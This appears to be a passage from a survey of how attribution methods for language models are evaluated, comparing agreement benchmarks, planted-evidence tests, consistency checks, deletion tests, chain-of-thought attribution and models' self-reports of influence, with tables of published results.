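The simplest method removes two symbols together and measures the change in output. Its score depended mostly on what replaced the symbols. For the language with two identical symbols, it scored 0.49 with blank vectors and 1.00 with symbols from other well-formed strings. For brackets, it scored 0.68 with blank vectors and 1.00 when each bracket changed type but stayed opening or closing, so that "(" became "[".

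Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network without errors must have learned the grammar. This holds for the first language but not for the brackets. They made each damaged string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network could reach 100% by counting. The accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the network learned nesting, but the perfect score from switching bracket types suggests that it did. Switching the first and last brackets of "(())" gives "[()]", which is well formed, while switching the first and third gives "[(])", which isn't. A network that only counted would treat the two the same, so the method could not have picked out the right partner every time.

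The study then moved to English. RoBERTa judged whether sentences were acceptable, and a parser supplied the pairs of linked words. Removing pairs of words scored 0.70 when blank vectors replaced them, but only 0.52 when the replacements were words drawn at random according to their frequency. On the bracket task, random symbols had done better than blanks, scoring 0.82. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem, meaning that a method that is reliable on a small artificial task may not be reliable on a large language model. The English result is inconclusive, however, because it relies on the parser's links as labels and, as they acknowledge, RoBERTa may not use those links.

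*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to natural text. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic novels and gives each a female, a male and a non-binary version. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt" and "They touch the heart of their Aunt". In a second set, every gendered word changes, so "Aunt" also becomes "Uncle". A model has to identify which version a sentence is, and the changed words are the labelled evidence.

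All the other words are the same in the three versions, so they can't help predict the label. BERT is right on 99.8% of the second set, so it must be using changed words nearly every time. The label still doesn't show which changed words it uses, since "She" alone would be enough. Wilming and colleagues therefore measure the share of the scores that falls on any of the changed words, so a method isn't penalized for highlighting only one.

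Wilming and colleagues compared eight methods on BERT. Integrated gradients, LIME and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values did best, but for most methods the share stayed below 0.25 when only the words for the subject changed. All eight did worse than a baseline that ignores the model and scores each word by how strongly its presence in the data is associated with the gender label. This result calls for caution about what the test measures, because they explicitly want attributions to mark words associated with the label in the data, and they criticise asking which words a model "uses". A method could therefore score lower for correctly showing that BERT's output depends on a name such as "Bella".

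They trace the low scores partly to gender bias from BERT's earlier training. As evidence, they note that almost every method did better on a small model they trained from scratch on their own sentences. But that model also has only one attention layer, so it may be easier to explain.

### Documents made from mixed sentences

Poerner and colleagues also ran a test with a weaker kind of planted evidence. They shuffled sentences from Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and had a network classify each one as positive or negative. If the network predicted "positive", the word that the attribution method scored highest should come from a sentence whose original review was positive. They did the same with newsgroup posts on 20 topics, and discarded documents for which the network predicted a topic that none of the ten sentences came from.

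The test needs no annotation, and each sentence stays intact, though the document as a whole makes no sense. The label is rough, because a positive review can contain a complaint and most contain neutral sentences. It also marks whole sentences, so a method can pass by picking an irrelevant word from the right sentence. A random word passes 66 to 70% of the time on the Yelp documents but only 19 to 22% of the time on the newsgroups, so the newsgroup version is more informative.

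LIMSSE, which failed the agreement test, was the best method here for most networks. It passed 91 to 94% of the time on Yelp and 83 to 89% on the newsgroups. Erasure with seven words blanked at a time also did better here than on agreement. On the LSTM for Yelp, it passed 93% of the time, compared with 74% for blanking one word. For agreement, also on an LSTM, blanking seven words passed 63% of the time and blanking one word 86%. A topic or an opinion usually shows in several neighbouring words, so removing one of them may change little. The number of a verb usually depends on a single noun, which is harder to locate when seven words are removed at once.

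LRP and DeepLIFT did well on both tests, so Poerner and colleagues recommend them for both kinds of task, and LIMSSE only for tasks like this one.

### Consistency

Without labels, researchers can test whether an attribution stays the same when the model's reasoning should not change. Ding and Koehn tested this in two ways, both based on the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg set out.

To test input consistency, Ding and Koehn replaced the nouns in a template sentence without changing their number or gender. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" might become "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The model should choose the pronoun in the same way for both sentences, so words in corresponding positions should get similar scores. They measured this similarity as the correlation between the two sets of scores.

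To test model consistency, they trained a smaller network to imitate the original and correlated the two networks' attributions for the same sentence. The smaller LSTM and QRNN each had one layer fewer than the original, and the smaller Transformer had 4 layers instead of 16.

The table gives the average correlations for number templates when the model predicts the right number, and for gender templates when it predicts "she":

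| Model | Method | Nouns changed, number | Nouns changed, gender | Smaller model, number | Smaller model, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| QRNN | Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
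| | Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Transformer | Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

On the Transformer, SmoothGrad is the most consistent method in every column and also agrees best with the labels. With the LSTM on the number templates, SmoothGrad passes the cue-against-attractor test more often than integrated gradients (0.950 against 0.888), but its scores are much less stable when the nouns change (0.481 against 0.736). Its lead on the labels comes almost entirely from sentences where the model's prediction is wrong. Where the prediction is right, the two methods are nearly level (0.951 and 0.941), so for those sentences there is little reason to choose between them on the labels, and integrated gradients is clearly better on consistency.

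A method can also be consistently wrong. On the QRNN's gender templates, gradient times input passes the label test 24% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, but its input consistency is 0.57. SmoothGrad passes 79% of the time, with a consistency of 0.18. Even a rule that always gave the third word the highest score would be perfectly consistent, without using the model at all. Ding and Koehn therefore trust an attribution only when it passes both kinds of test.

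Low consistency does not prove that a method is bad either. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so even two runs on the same sentence would differ somewhat. The number templates come from only 24 patterns, so chance could also affect the results. The test with a smaller model has a deeper problem, because it assumes that two networks with the same outputs compute them in the same way. Hao's counting network and state network agree on every string but compute the answer differently, so faithful attributions for them might well differ.

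### Deleting words

The most common test without labels removes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the words mattered, the output should change a lot. The reverse version keeps only the top words, which should be enough to preserve the output.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use both versions on current language models. They blank out embeddings and record the probability of the correct next token. Their overall score is the probability that remains when the model keeps only the top words, minus the probability that remains when it loses them, summarised over different numbers of words. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

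| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

DePass and Layer-wise Target Propagation, the paper's own method, are both decomposition methods. Layer-wise Target Propagation passes credit through the attention weights, as AttnLRP does, but the comparison of input attributions includes neither AttnLRP nor LRP. DePass is far better than random on questions and far worse on film reviews, so results depend heavily on the task even for one model.

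These tests measure the model's own response and work on any text. But the output may change simply because the damaged text is unlike the training data. The tests can also favour methods that resemble them. If a test blanks one word and records the fall in the logit, erasure with a blank vector always chooses the word with the largest fall, so no other method can beat it.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the way of removing words affects the result. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest. They either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts, leaving out tokens that were typical of one label. They then calculated how much of the prediction survived:

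$$\text{retention} = \frac{s_{\text{kept}} - s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{full}}$ is the model's score for its answer on the whole text, $s_{\text{kept}}$ is the score after the change, and $s_{\text{empty}}$ is the score with no text. In their example, a model scores "positive" at 0.78 for "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" and at 0.50 with no text. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the score is 0.72 and the retention is 0.22/0.28 ≈ 0.79. If other words fill the gaps, as in "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61 and the retention to 0.39.

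To interpret such values, Basu and Chakraborty repeated the procedure with 50 random token sets of the same size. A method's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats, so a method no better than chance would get about 50%. They tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models and four English datasets.

Whether words were deleted or replaced sometimes reversed the verdict. For a Llama 3.2 model deciding whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For the same model on long film reviews, the rates were 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the sentence task, both were about 77%. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and in 5 of 28 comparisons for attention weights, the choice between deletion and replacement moved the rate across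 that line. They recommend reporting both rates and treating a large gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. If a method's choices were no better than random, the standard error over 500 texts would be about 1.3 percentage points. Six of the 18 are within about two standard errors of 50%, so they are not clearly worse than random. Others are far below 50%, such as the 29.5% for gradients on GPT-2 in the sentence task. Detecting this requires the random sets, because a raw retention value doesn't show what a different 20% of the words would have achieved.

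Results in other languages varied even more. With deletion, attention weights had a win rate on French reviews of 15.8% for GPT-2 and 80.8% for Llama 3.1. These figures can't be used to rank languages, because each language had its own dataset. When Basu and Chakraborty translated the same English reviews into French and German, GPT-2's rate rose from 15.8% to 37.6% for French and fell from 52.4% to 34.1% for German.

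### Whether the tests favour the same methods

For some models, tests with planted cues and tests with grammatical labels lead to the same choice of method. On BERT, the size of the gradient finds planted tokens very well and gradient times input finds them poorly. Arras and colleagues found the same order on agreement, with mean reciprocal ranks of 0.72 and 0.32 on BERT base. On the LSTM, the order reverses in both kinds of test. Gradient times input finds planted tokens at least as well as the size of the gradient in eight of nine settings, and it scored 0.73 against 0.63 in the agreement test of Poerner and colleagues. A bias towards subjects couldn't explain the results with planted tokens, which aren't nouns and can appear anywhere in a text. The agreement tests therefore seem to reflect a real difference between these two methods.

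The plain gradient clearly fails both against labels and in deletion tests. It was close to chance at finding the labelled subjects in the Llama 3.2 models, and in the deletion tests by Jantsch and colleagues it was close to random for Llama-3.1-8B on all three tasks. Gradient times input was somewhat better than chance at finding subjects, and it clearly beat random on only one of the three deletion tasks.

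Test results differ more for the better methods. LIMSSE performs best on mixed documents but fails on agreement, and whether SmoothGrad or integrated gradients scores higher on the LSTM depends on whether the test uses labels or consistency. Most other comparisons are between studies that used different models, tasks and versions of each method, so they can't show how closely the rankings would match on a single model.

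The tests may also agree about methods but not about individual texts. Basu and Chakraborty compared each text's win rate with how much the top-ranked tokens overlapped with words that people had marked as the reason for the answer. Across about 400 texts for each of three models, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value, and the sample was probably large enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 or more. In that task, an attribution that matched the human choice was no more likely to contain the words that preserved the model's answer. However, people were marking reasons for an inference between two sentences, which is less clear-cut than marking the subject of a verb.

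## Whether results on agreement carry over to longer reasoning

The fifth premise is that a method that finds a verb's subject will also find what matters in other predictions. But agreement is an unusually simple task, and people mostly want explanations of longer answers. Suppose a model gets the problem "There are 3 boxes with 12 keys in each. Someone loses 4 keys. How many are left?" and writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 4 = 32. The answer is 32." Explaining the final "32" is harder in several ways than explaining "are" in an agreement task.

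### What the agreement task leaves out

The obvious foil for "are" is "is", but "32" has many possible foils. If the foil is "40", the result of adding the 4, a contrastive attribution should highlight "loses". If the foil is "36", it should highlight "loses 4". If the foil is "31", a subtraction error, there may be nothing in the problem to highlight. A benchmark would need a separate label for each foil.

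Most agreement sentences have a single evidence token. In a word problem where someone has 3 boxes of 12 items and loses 4, the answer "32" depends on "3", "12", "loses" and "4" together. Changing 12 to 10 lowers the answer by 6 when there are 3 boxes and by 10 when there are 5, so the effect of one number depends on another. One score per token can't express this interaction, and a test with one evidence token can't show how a method handles it.

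The context is also short. GPT-2's inputs average 11 tokens in the agreement set that Arras and colleagues built. The agent tasks in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* average 12,374 tokens, so erasure would need more than 12,000 runs of the model to explain one prediction. Small errors would also add up over a text that long. If every token's score were 0.001 logits too high, the errors would total about 12 logits, four times the score of an evidence token that contributes 3 logits.

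In an agreement sentence, the word that shows whether to use the singular or plural is in the prompt. In other tasks, the answer may depend on facts or skills stored in the model's weights. To complete "The capital of France is", a model uses the word "France" to retrieve "Paris" from its weights. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* describes a small model that had written "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and then ranked the digit 0 above the correct 1. The text contains the numbers but not the calculation, so a heatmap over the text can't show where the calculation went wrong.

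Finally, the verb in an agreement task directly follows text the model didn't write, whereas the final "32" follows the model's own working, and the model can copy it from the sentence before. A faithful attribution of that last step would give most of the credit to the earlier "32", but a user wouldn't learn from it which parts of the problem mattered.

### Agreement as a stand-in for harder tasks

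The best argument for still using agreement is that passing the test is a minimum requirement. If a method can't find "keys" when grammar identifies it as the evidence and an intervention shows that the model used it, there is little reason to trust the method on a page of text where nobody can check its results. The test also takes few resources to run, and random labelling errors shouldn't change the ranking of methods much. Users can tune settings on its labels, such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad.

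A method that fails on agreement can still do well on other tasks. LIMSSE, which uses short snippets, failed on agreement but was the best method for most networks on documents made from mixed sentences. If the labels and scoring are sound, a failure on agreement shows that the method misses single, distant words that affect the tested model's output. This is a serious fault in a general-purpose method, because most long texts contain such words, but it may not matter for a topic classifier.

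Passing an agreement test tells us less about a method than failing one. A general-purpose method has to pass, but a method that passes could still fail at everything agreement doesn't test. For example, a method that treats attention weights as fixed can find the subject of a verb and still miss a word like the repeated name in the indirect object task.

Developers can also tune their methods to the benchmark. The method of Jantsch and colleagues, for instance, has adjustable weights that set how much credit passes through the two paths of each feed-forward block and the three paths of each attention head. Someone could choose the weights that give subjects the highest scores. A larger test set wouldn't prevent this, because the tuning would exploit real features of agreement sentences rather than random noise.

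Another objection is that rankings change even when the task stays the same, as they did between GPT-2 and Llama. They may be more stable across tasks on a single model. Jantsch and colleagues tested nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B with three tasks. Rank correlations calculated from their published scores are 0.82 between completing facts and answering questions, 0.75 between questions and film reviews, and 0.68 between facts and reviews. Their own method came first on all three tasks, and leaving it out lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74.

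This is only weak evidence about longer reasoning, because it covers just nine methods and all three tasks used the same deletion test on single-token predictions. But it suggests that the choice of model may matter as much as the choice of task. An agreement test on the model one wants to explain is probably more useful than a more realistic test on a different model.

To test the premise directly, a study would score the same methods on the same models, using both agreement and longer reasoning tasks, and correlate the results. None of the studies discussed here does this, though others may have.

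### Explaining real failures

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applies AttnLRP to mistakes that Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters made on four common benchmarks. The benchmarks are IFEval (instruction following), GAIA2 (long tasks that require tools), MATH (mathematics) and EvalPlus (programming).

The study explains the earliest token at which an answer leaves a correct path. Four language models propose this token independently, and people then check and correct the majority choice. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models named exactly the same token in 56 to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89%. Three places is a large gap when explaining a single token. In "The keys to the cabinet are", "are" comes three places after "to", and the two predictions have different explanations. The human check should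 catch many such errors.

When the foil replaces the wrong token, the model must be able to continue to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit must also exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the foil's probability.

Only about a fifth of the 926 failures met these conditions, with the share ranging from 17% on GAIA2 to 41% on MATH. The most common obstacle was the lack of a valid foil, which excluded 67% of the failures on IFEval and 68% on GAIA2. On EvalPlus, the larger problem was failure to find the error token, which excluded 43%. The failures that met the conditions resemble agreement, with one decisive token, one clear alternative and a definite preference between them. The conditions exclude errors that build up over several steps, which the study leaves to future work. The study also switched off the models' separate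 reasoning text on every benchmark except GAIA2.

Changing the foil had only a moderate effect within this selection. The study tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

On three of the benchmarks, the heatmap alone seemed to explain most of the failures. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even after the study traced the credit through the model's layers. The most common explanation was that the model had given too little weight to relevant words. In one example, the smallest model writes a comma when prompted for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. AttnLRP doesn't mark the word "commas" as counting against the error in that model, but it does in the 4-billion-parameter model.

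Two human annotators judged whether heatmaps explained the model's failures. They agreed in only 47 to 71% of cases at first, and in 88% of EvalPlus cases after discussing the categories. They were also judging plausibility. A reader who knows that the model broke the rule will find a heatmap that gives "commas" little or no relevance convincing, but the heatmap would look the same if the model had used the word and AttnLRP had missed it. Deleting the rule from the prompt would help distinguish these cases, because the model's preference for the comma should hardly change if it did not use the rule.

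The study also treats the start marker inconsistently. It leaves special tokens out when it scales its heatmaps, because they often get very high scores that carry little information about the text. But when the start marker dominates the explanation of one MATH failure, the study takes this as evidence of a bias inside the model.

The study did compare methods with an intervention. For 60 failures, it masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the error. The table shows these results beside the agreement results for Llama from Arras and colleagues:

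| Method | Tokens masked, Qwen3 (lower is better) | Error removed | Agreement rank score, Llama 1B and 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 0.81 and 0.76 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 2.0 | 100% | 0.53 and 0.62 |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 0.37 and 0.31 |

The methods rank in the same order in both tests, which is mildly encouraging for the fifth premise. But AttnLRP's large lead over LRP on agreement shrinks to 0.3 tokens here. The tests differ in both model family and task, so the comparison can't show which caused the change. The masking test also has no random baseline, and it counts a switch to another wrong token as a success.

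### The model's own reasoning text

Researchers who study a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, usually hold the text fixed. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, runs each model once per question and records its output. It then applies every attribution method to that output and measures how each deletion changes the output's probability. This makes the comparison between methods fair, because they all explain the same text.

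Freezing the text also changes what is being measured. Deleting "3 × 12 = 36" from the keys example leaves "The answer is 32" just as likely, because "36 − 4 = 32" is still there to copy from. If the model had to write the rest again, it might work out 36 again or make a mistake. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish effects within one fixed text from effects on everything the model might have written. They study fixed texts, partly because generating new ones takes much more computation.

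Their method, AttriCoT, divides the problem and the answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time and measures how probable each later unit remains. It then fits a linear model:

$$\frac{1}{n_t}\log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier units}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{i<t} \beta_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $y_t$ is the unit to explain and $n_t$ is its number of tokens. Each $z_i$ is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\beta_{i,t}$ is the importance of unit i for unit t. One run per removed unit is enough to score that unit's effect on every later unit, so the results show which sentences influenced which others, as well as which influenced the final answer.

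In the default version, the regression adds little. It has as many distinct measurements as unknowns, so without the optional penalty on large coefficients the fit is exact, and each $\beta_{i,t}$ is the fall in average log-probability when unit i is missing. This is erasure by deletion, applied to sentences, and it has the same weakness with duplicate cues. If the model writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then "So there are 36 keys", removing either sentence leaves the other, and both may score close to zero.

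Chains of thought often repeat themselves, so this could be common. A larger version of AttriCoT also removes random pairs of units, as many pairs as there are units. In a text with 41 units, that covers only 5% of the 820 possible pairs, and a linear model can't represent an interaction between two sentences anyway.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on five datasets with four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they report improvements of up to 15 to 30% over an earlier method that masks sentences and 70 to 165% over asking a language model which steps mattered. The test favours AttriCoT because the score measures how the text's probability changes as units are removed, and AttriCoT ranks units by nearly the same quantity.

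Explaining an answer reached through intermediate steps requires combining the effects of those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) argues that existing methods connect the answer directly to the prompt and ignore what the generated text contributes. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph that divides the credit for each piece of generated text among the earlier pieces, in shares that sum to 1, and then adds up the credit along every path back to the prompt.

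Suppose that "The answer is 32" owes 0.8 to "36 − 4 = 32" and 0.2 directly to the sentence about losing keys. The subtraction owes half to that sentence and half to "3 × 12 = 36", which owes everything to the sentence about boxes. The two sentences of the problem then get

$$\text{boxes: } 0.8 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.4 \qquad \text{losing keys: } 0.2 + 0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.6$$

Counting only direct influence would give the boxes 0 and the lost keys 0.2, so the paths matter. Walker and Ewetz report that adding the graph to existing methods produces average faithfulness gains of up to 40%.

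Shares that sum to 1 can't show that a sentence worked against the answer, though. If the pieces are whole sentences, irrelevant details can also get credit. If the first step had been "3 × 12 = 36 brass keys", a sentence about brass in the problem would get some credit for "32", although the answer doesn't depend on the metal.

All these methods assume that the reasoning text affects the answer. The answer might already be determined before the model writes the steps, and removing a step would then measure only how coherent the text is. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) addresses this for all but one of its models by computing attributions only for texts where the full reasoning does better than no reasoning. This serves the same purpose as checking that a model uses the subject before scoring an attribution against it. The results for those models therefore apply only to questions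 where the reasoning helped.

### String matching as a label

Long texts rarely come with labels like "the subject of the verb", so researchers have to find substitutes. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) had models write a person's biography using only a given list of single facts. They labelled each sentence of the biography with the fact whose wording resembles it most, and called this label a "quasi-ground truth".

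This label has the same weakness as a label on the subject, because it marks what the answer resembles rather than what the model used. If the list contains both "born in Amsterdam" and "nationality: Dutch", the model could write "Dutch" because of either. If the person is famous, the model might write the word from memory.

The choice of label has a large effect on which methods look good. A method passed if its top sentence was among those with the two highest distinct matching scores:

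| Method | Agreement with string matching |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.996 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.905 |
| The paper's own method, ESCI | 0.712 |
| Gradient times input | 0.159 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.128 |

Someone who treated string matching as the correct answer would choose attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, and reject sentence removal, although sentence removal is the only method in the table that measures how the model responds to a change. The results also depend on which method is the reference. When sentence removal is the reference, the top string match passes 100% of the time, so ties or the rule about the two highest scores may affect these figures.

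Rezaee and colleagues also tested the label, which came from string matching, as if it were an attribution method. They had the model rewrite the biography from only the selected facts, and then without them, and measured how much better the first version preserved the target sentence. When they judged this by whether the new text implied the sentence, the label did worse than the methods it was meant to evaluate, with a gap of 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.108 for ESCI and 0.131 for a version of LIME.

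Measured by the probability of the exact original wording instead, string matching was far ahead, with a gap of 0.725 compared with 0.421 for LIME. String matching therefore seems better at finding where the words came from than what the content depended on. This makes its poor match with sentence removal puzzling, because sentence removal also measures the probability of the original wording. One possible reason is that the facts overlap. Removing all the matching facts at once makes the wording unlikely, but when only one is removed, the others may make up for it.

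Other benchmarks label the text that supports an answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) aims to show users the tokens behind a response. It reports accuracy gains of 11 to 23% on two benchmarks and a perfect score on a third, where the task is to look up a value by its key. If the keys and values are arbitrary, the model can't already know the answer, so the labelled token must be the source, much like a planted cue. With ordinary facts, the model might have given the same answer without the passage that supports it.

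### What models say they used

A user could also ask the model which information it relied on. Rezaee and colleagues had models score the importance of the facts behind biographies they had written. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than ESCI (0.066 against 0.108) when judged by whether the new text implied the original sentence, but Gemma-2-9B did better (0.289 against 0.228). Both models did worse than ESCI when judged by exact wording.

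In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compare such statements with an intervention. They ask a model a short factual question with a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X", and ask the same question four times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model answered X with it but at most once without it. They count it as not influential if the model answered X at least three times without it, or didn't answer X even with it. They discard the cases in between. The model also has to end its answer by naming the information it relied on, or by saying that it relied on none.

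The score, balanced accuracy, is the average of how often the model credits influential suggestions and how often it leaves the others uncredited. Random statements score 0.50, as do models that always or never credit the suggestion. Eleven frontier models scored only 0.50 to 0.66, and nine of them credited just 1 to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53. GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 0.66, because it credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

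Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on statements corrected by the intervention, and their scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The gain is less impressive given that a rule that ignores the model, and attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match, scored 0.76–0.89. The rule works because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Among answers that match the suggestion, where the rule can only score 0.50, the three main trained models scored 0.69–0.82, so they had learned more than the rule.

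A model's reasoning text and its final statement can also disagree. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its score rose to 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the final statement. When they instead trained the same base model on the final statement, that statement contradicted the draft in 26% of the responses whose reasoning contained one.

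The influence labels are also somewhat noisy. Suppose a model always gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, and gives it half the time when the suggestion is absent. In four tries without the suggestion, it has about a 31% chance of giving that answer at most once and the same chance of giving it at least three times, so the same question could get either label. In a check of 100 of the trained model's errors, annotators questioned 8 of the influence labels.

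Zhou and colleagues didn't test token-attribution methods, but their labels could be used to do so. A method should give the suggestion a substantial score when removing it changes the answer. When removing it doesn't change the answer, a high score could still be faithful, so it can't count against the method. For example, if a model has learned that the answer is "Paris" and the user also suggests "Paris", removing the suggestion changes nothing, but the model may still have used it. The same problem arose with "Many people have", except that here one of the two cues is in the weights. Zhou and colleagues also say that "non-influential" doesn't rule out internal reliance.
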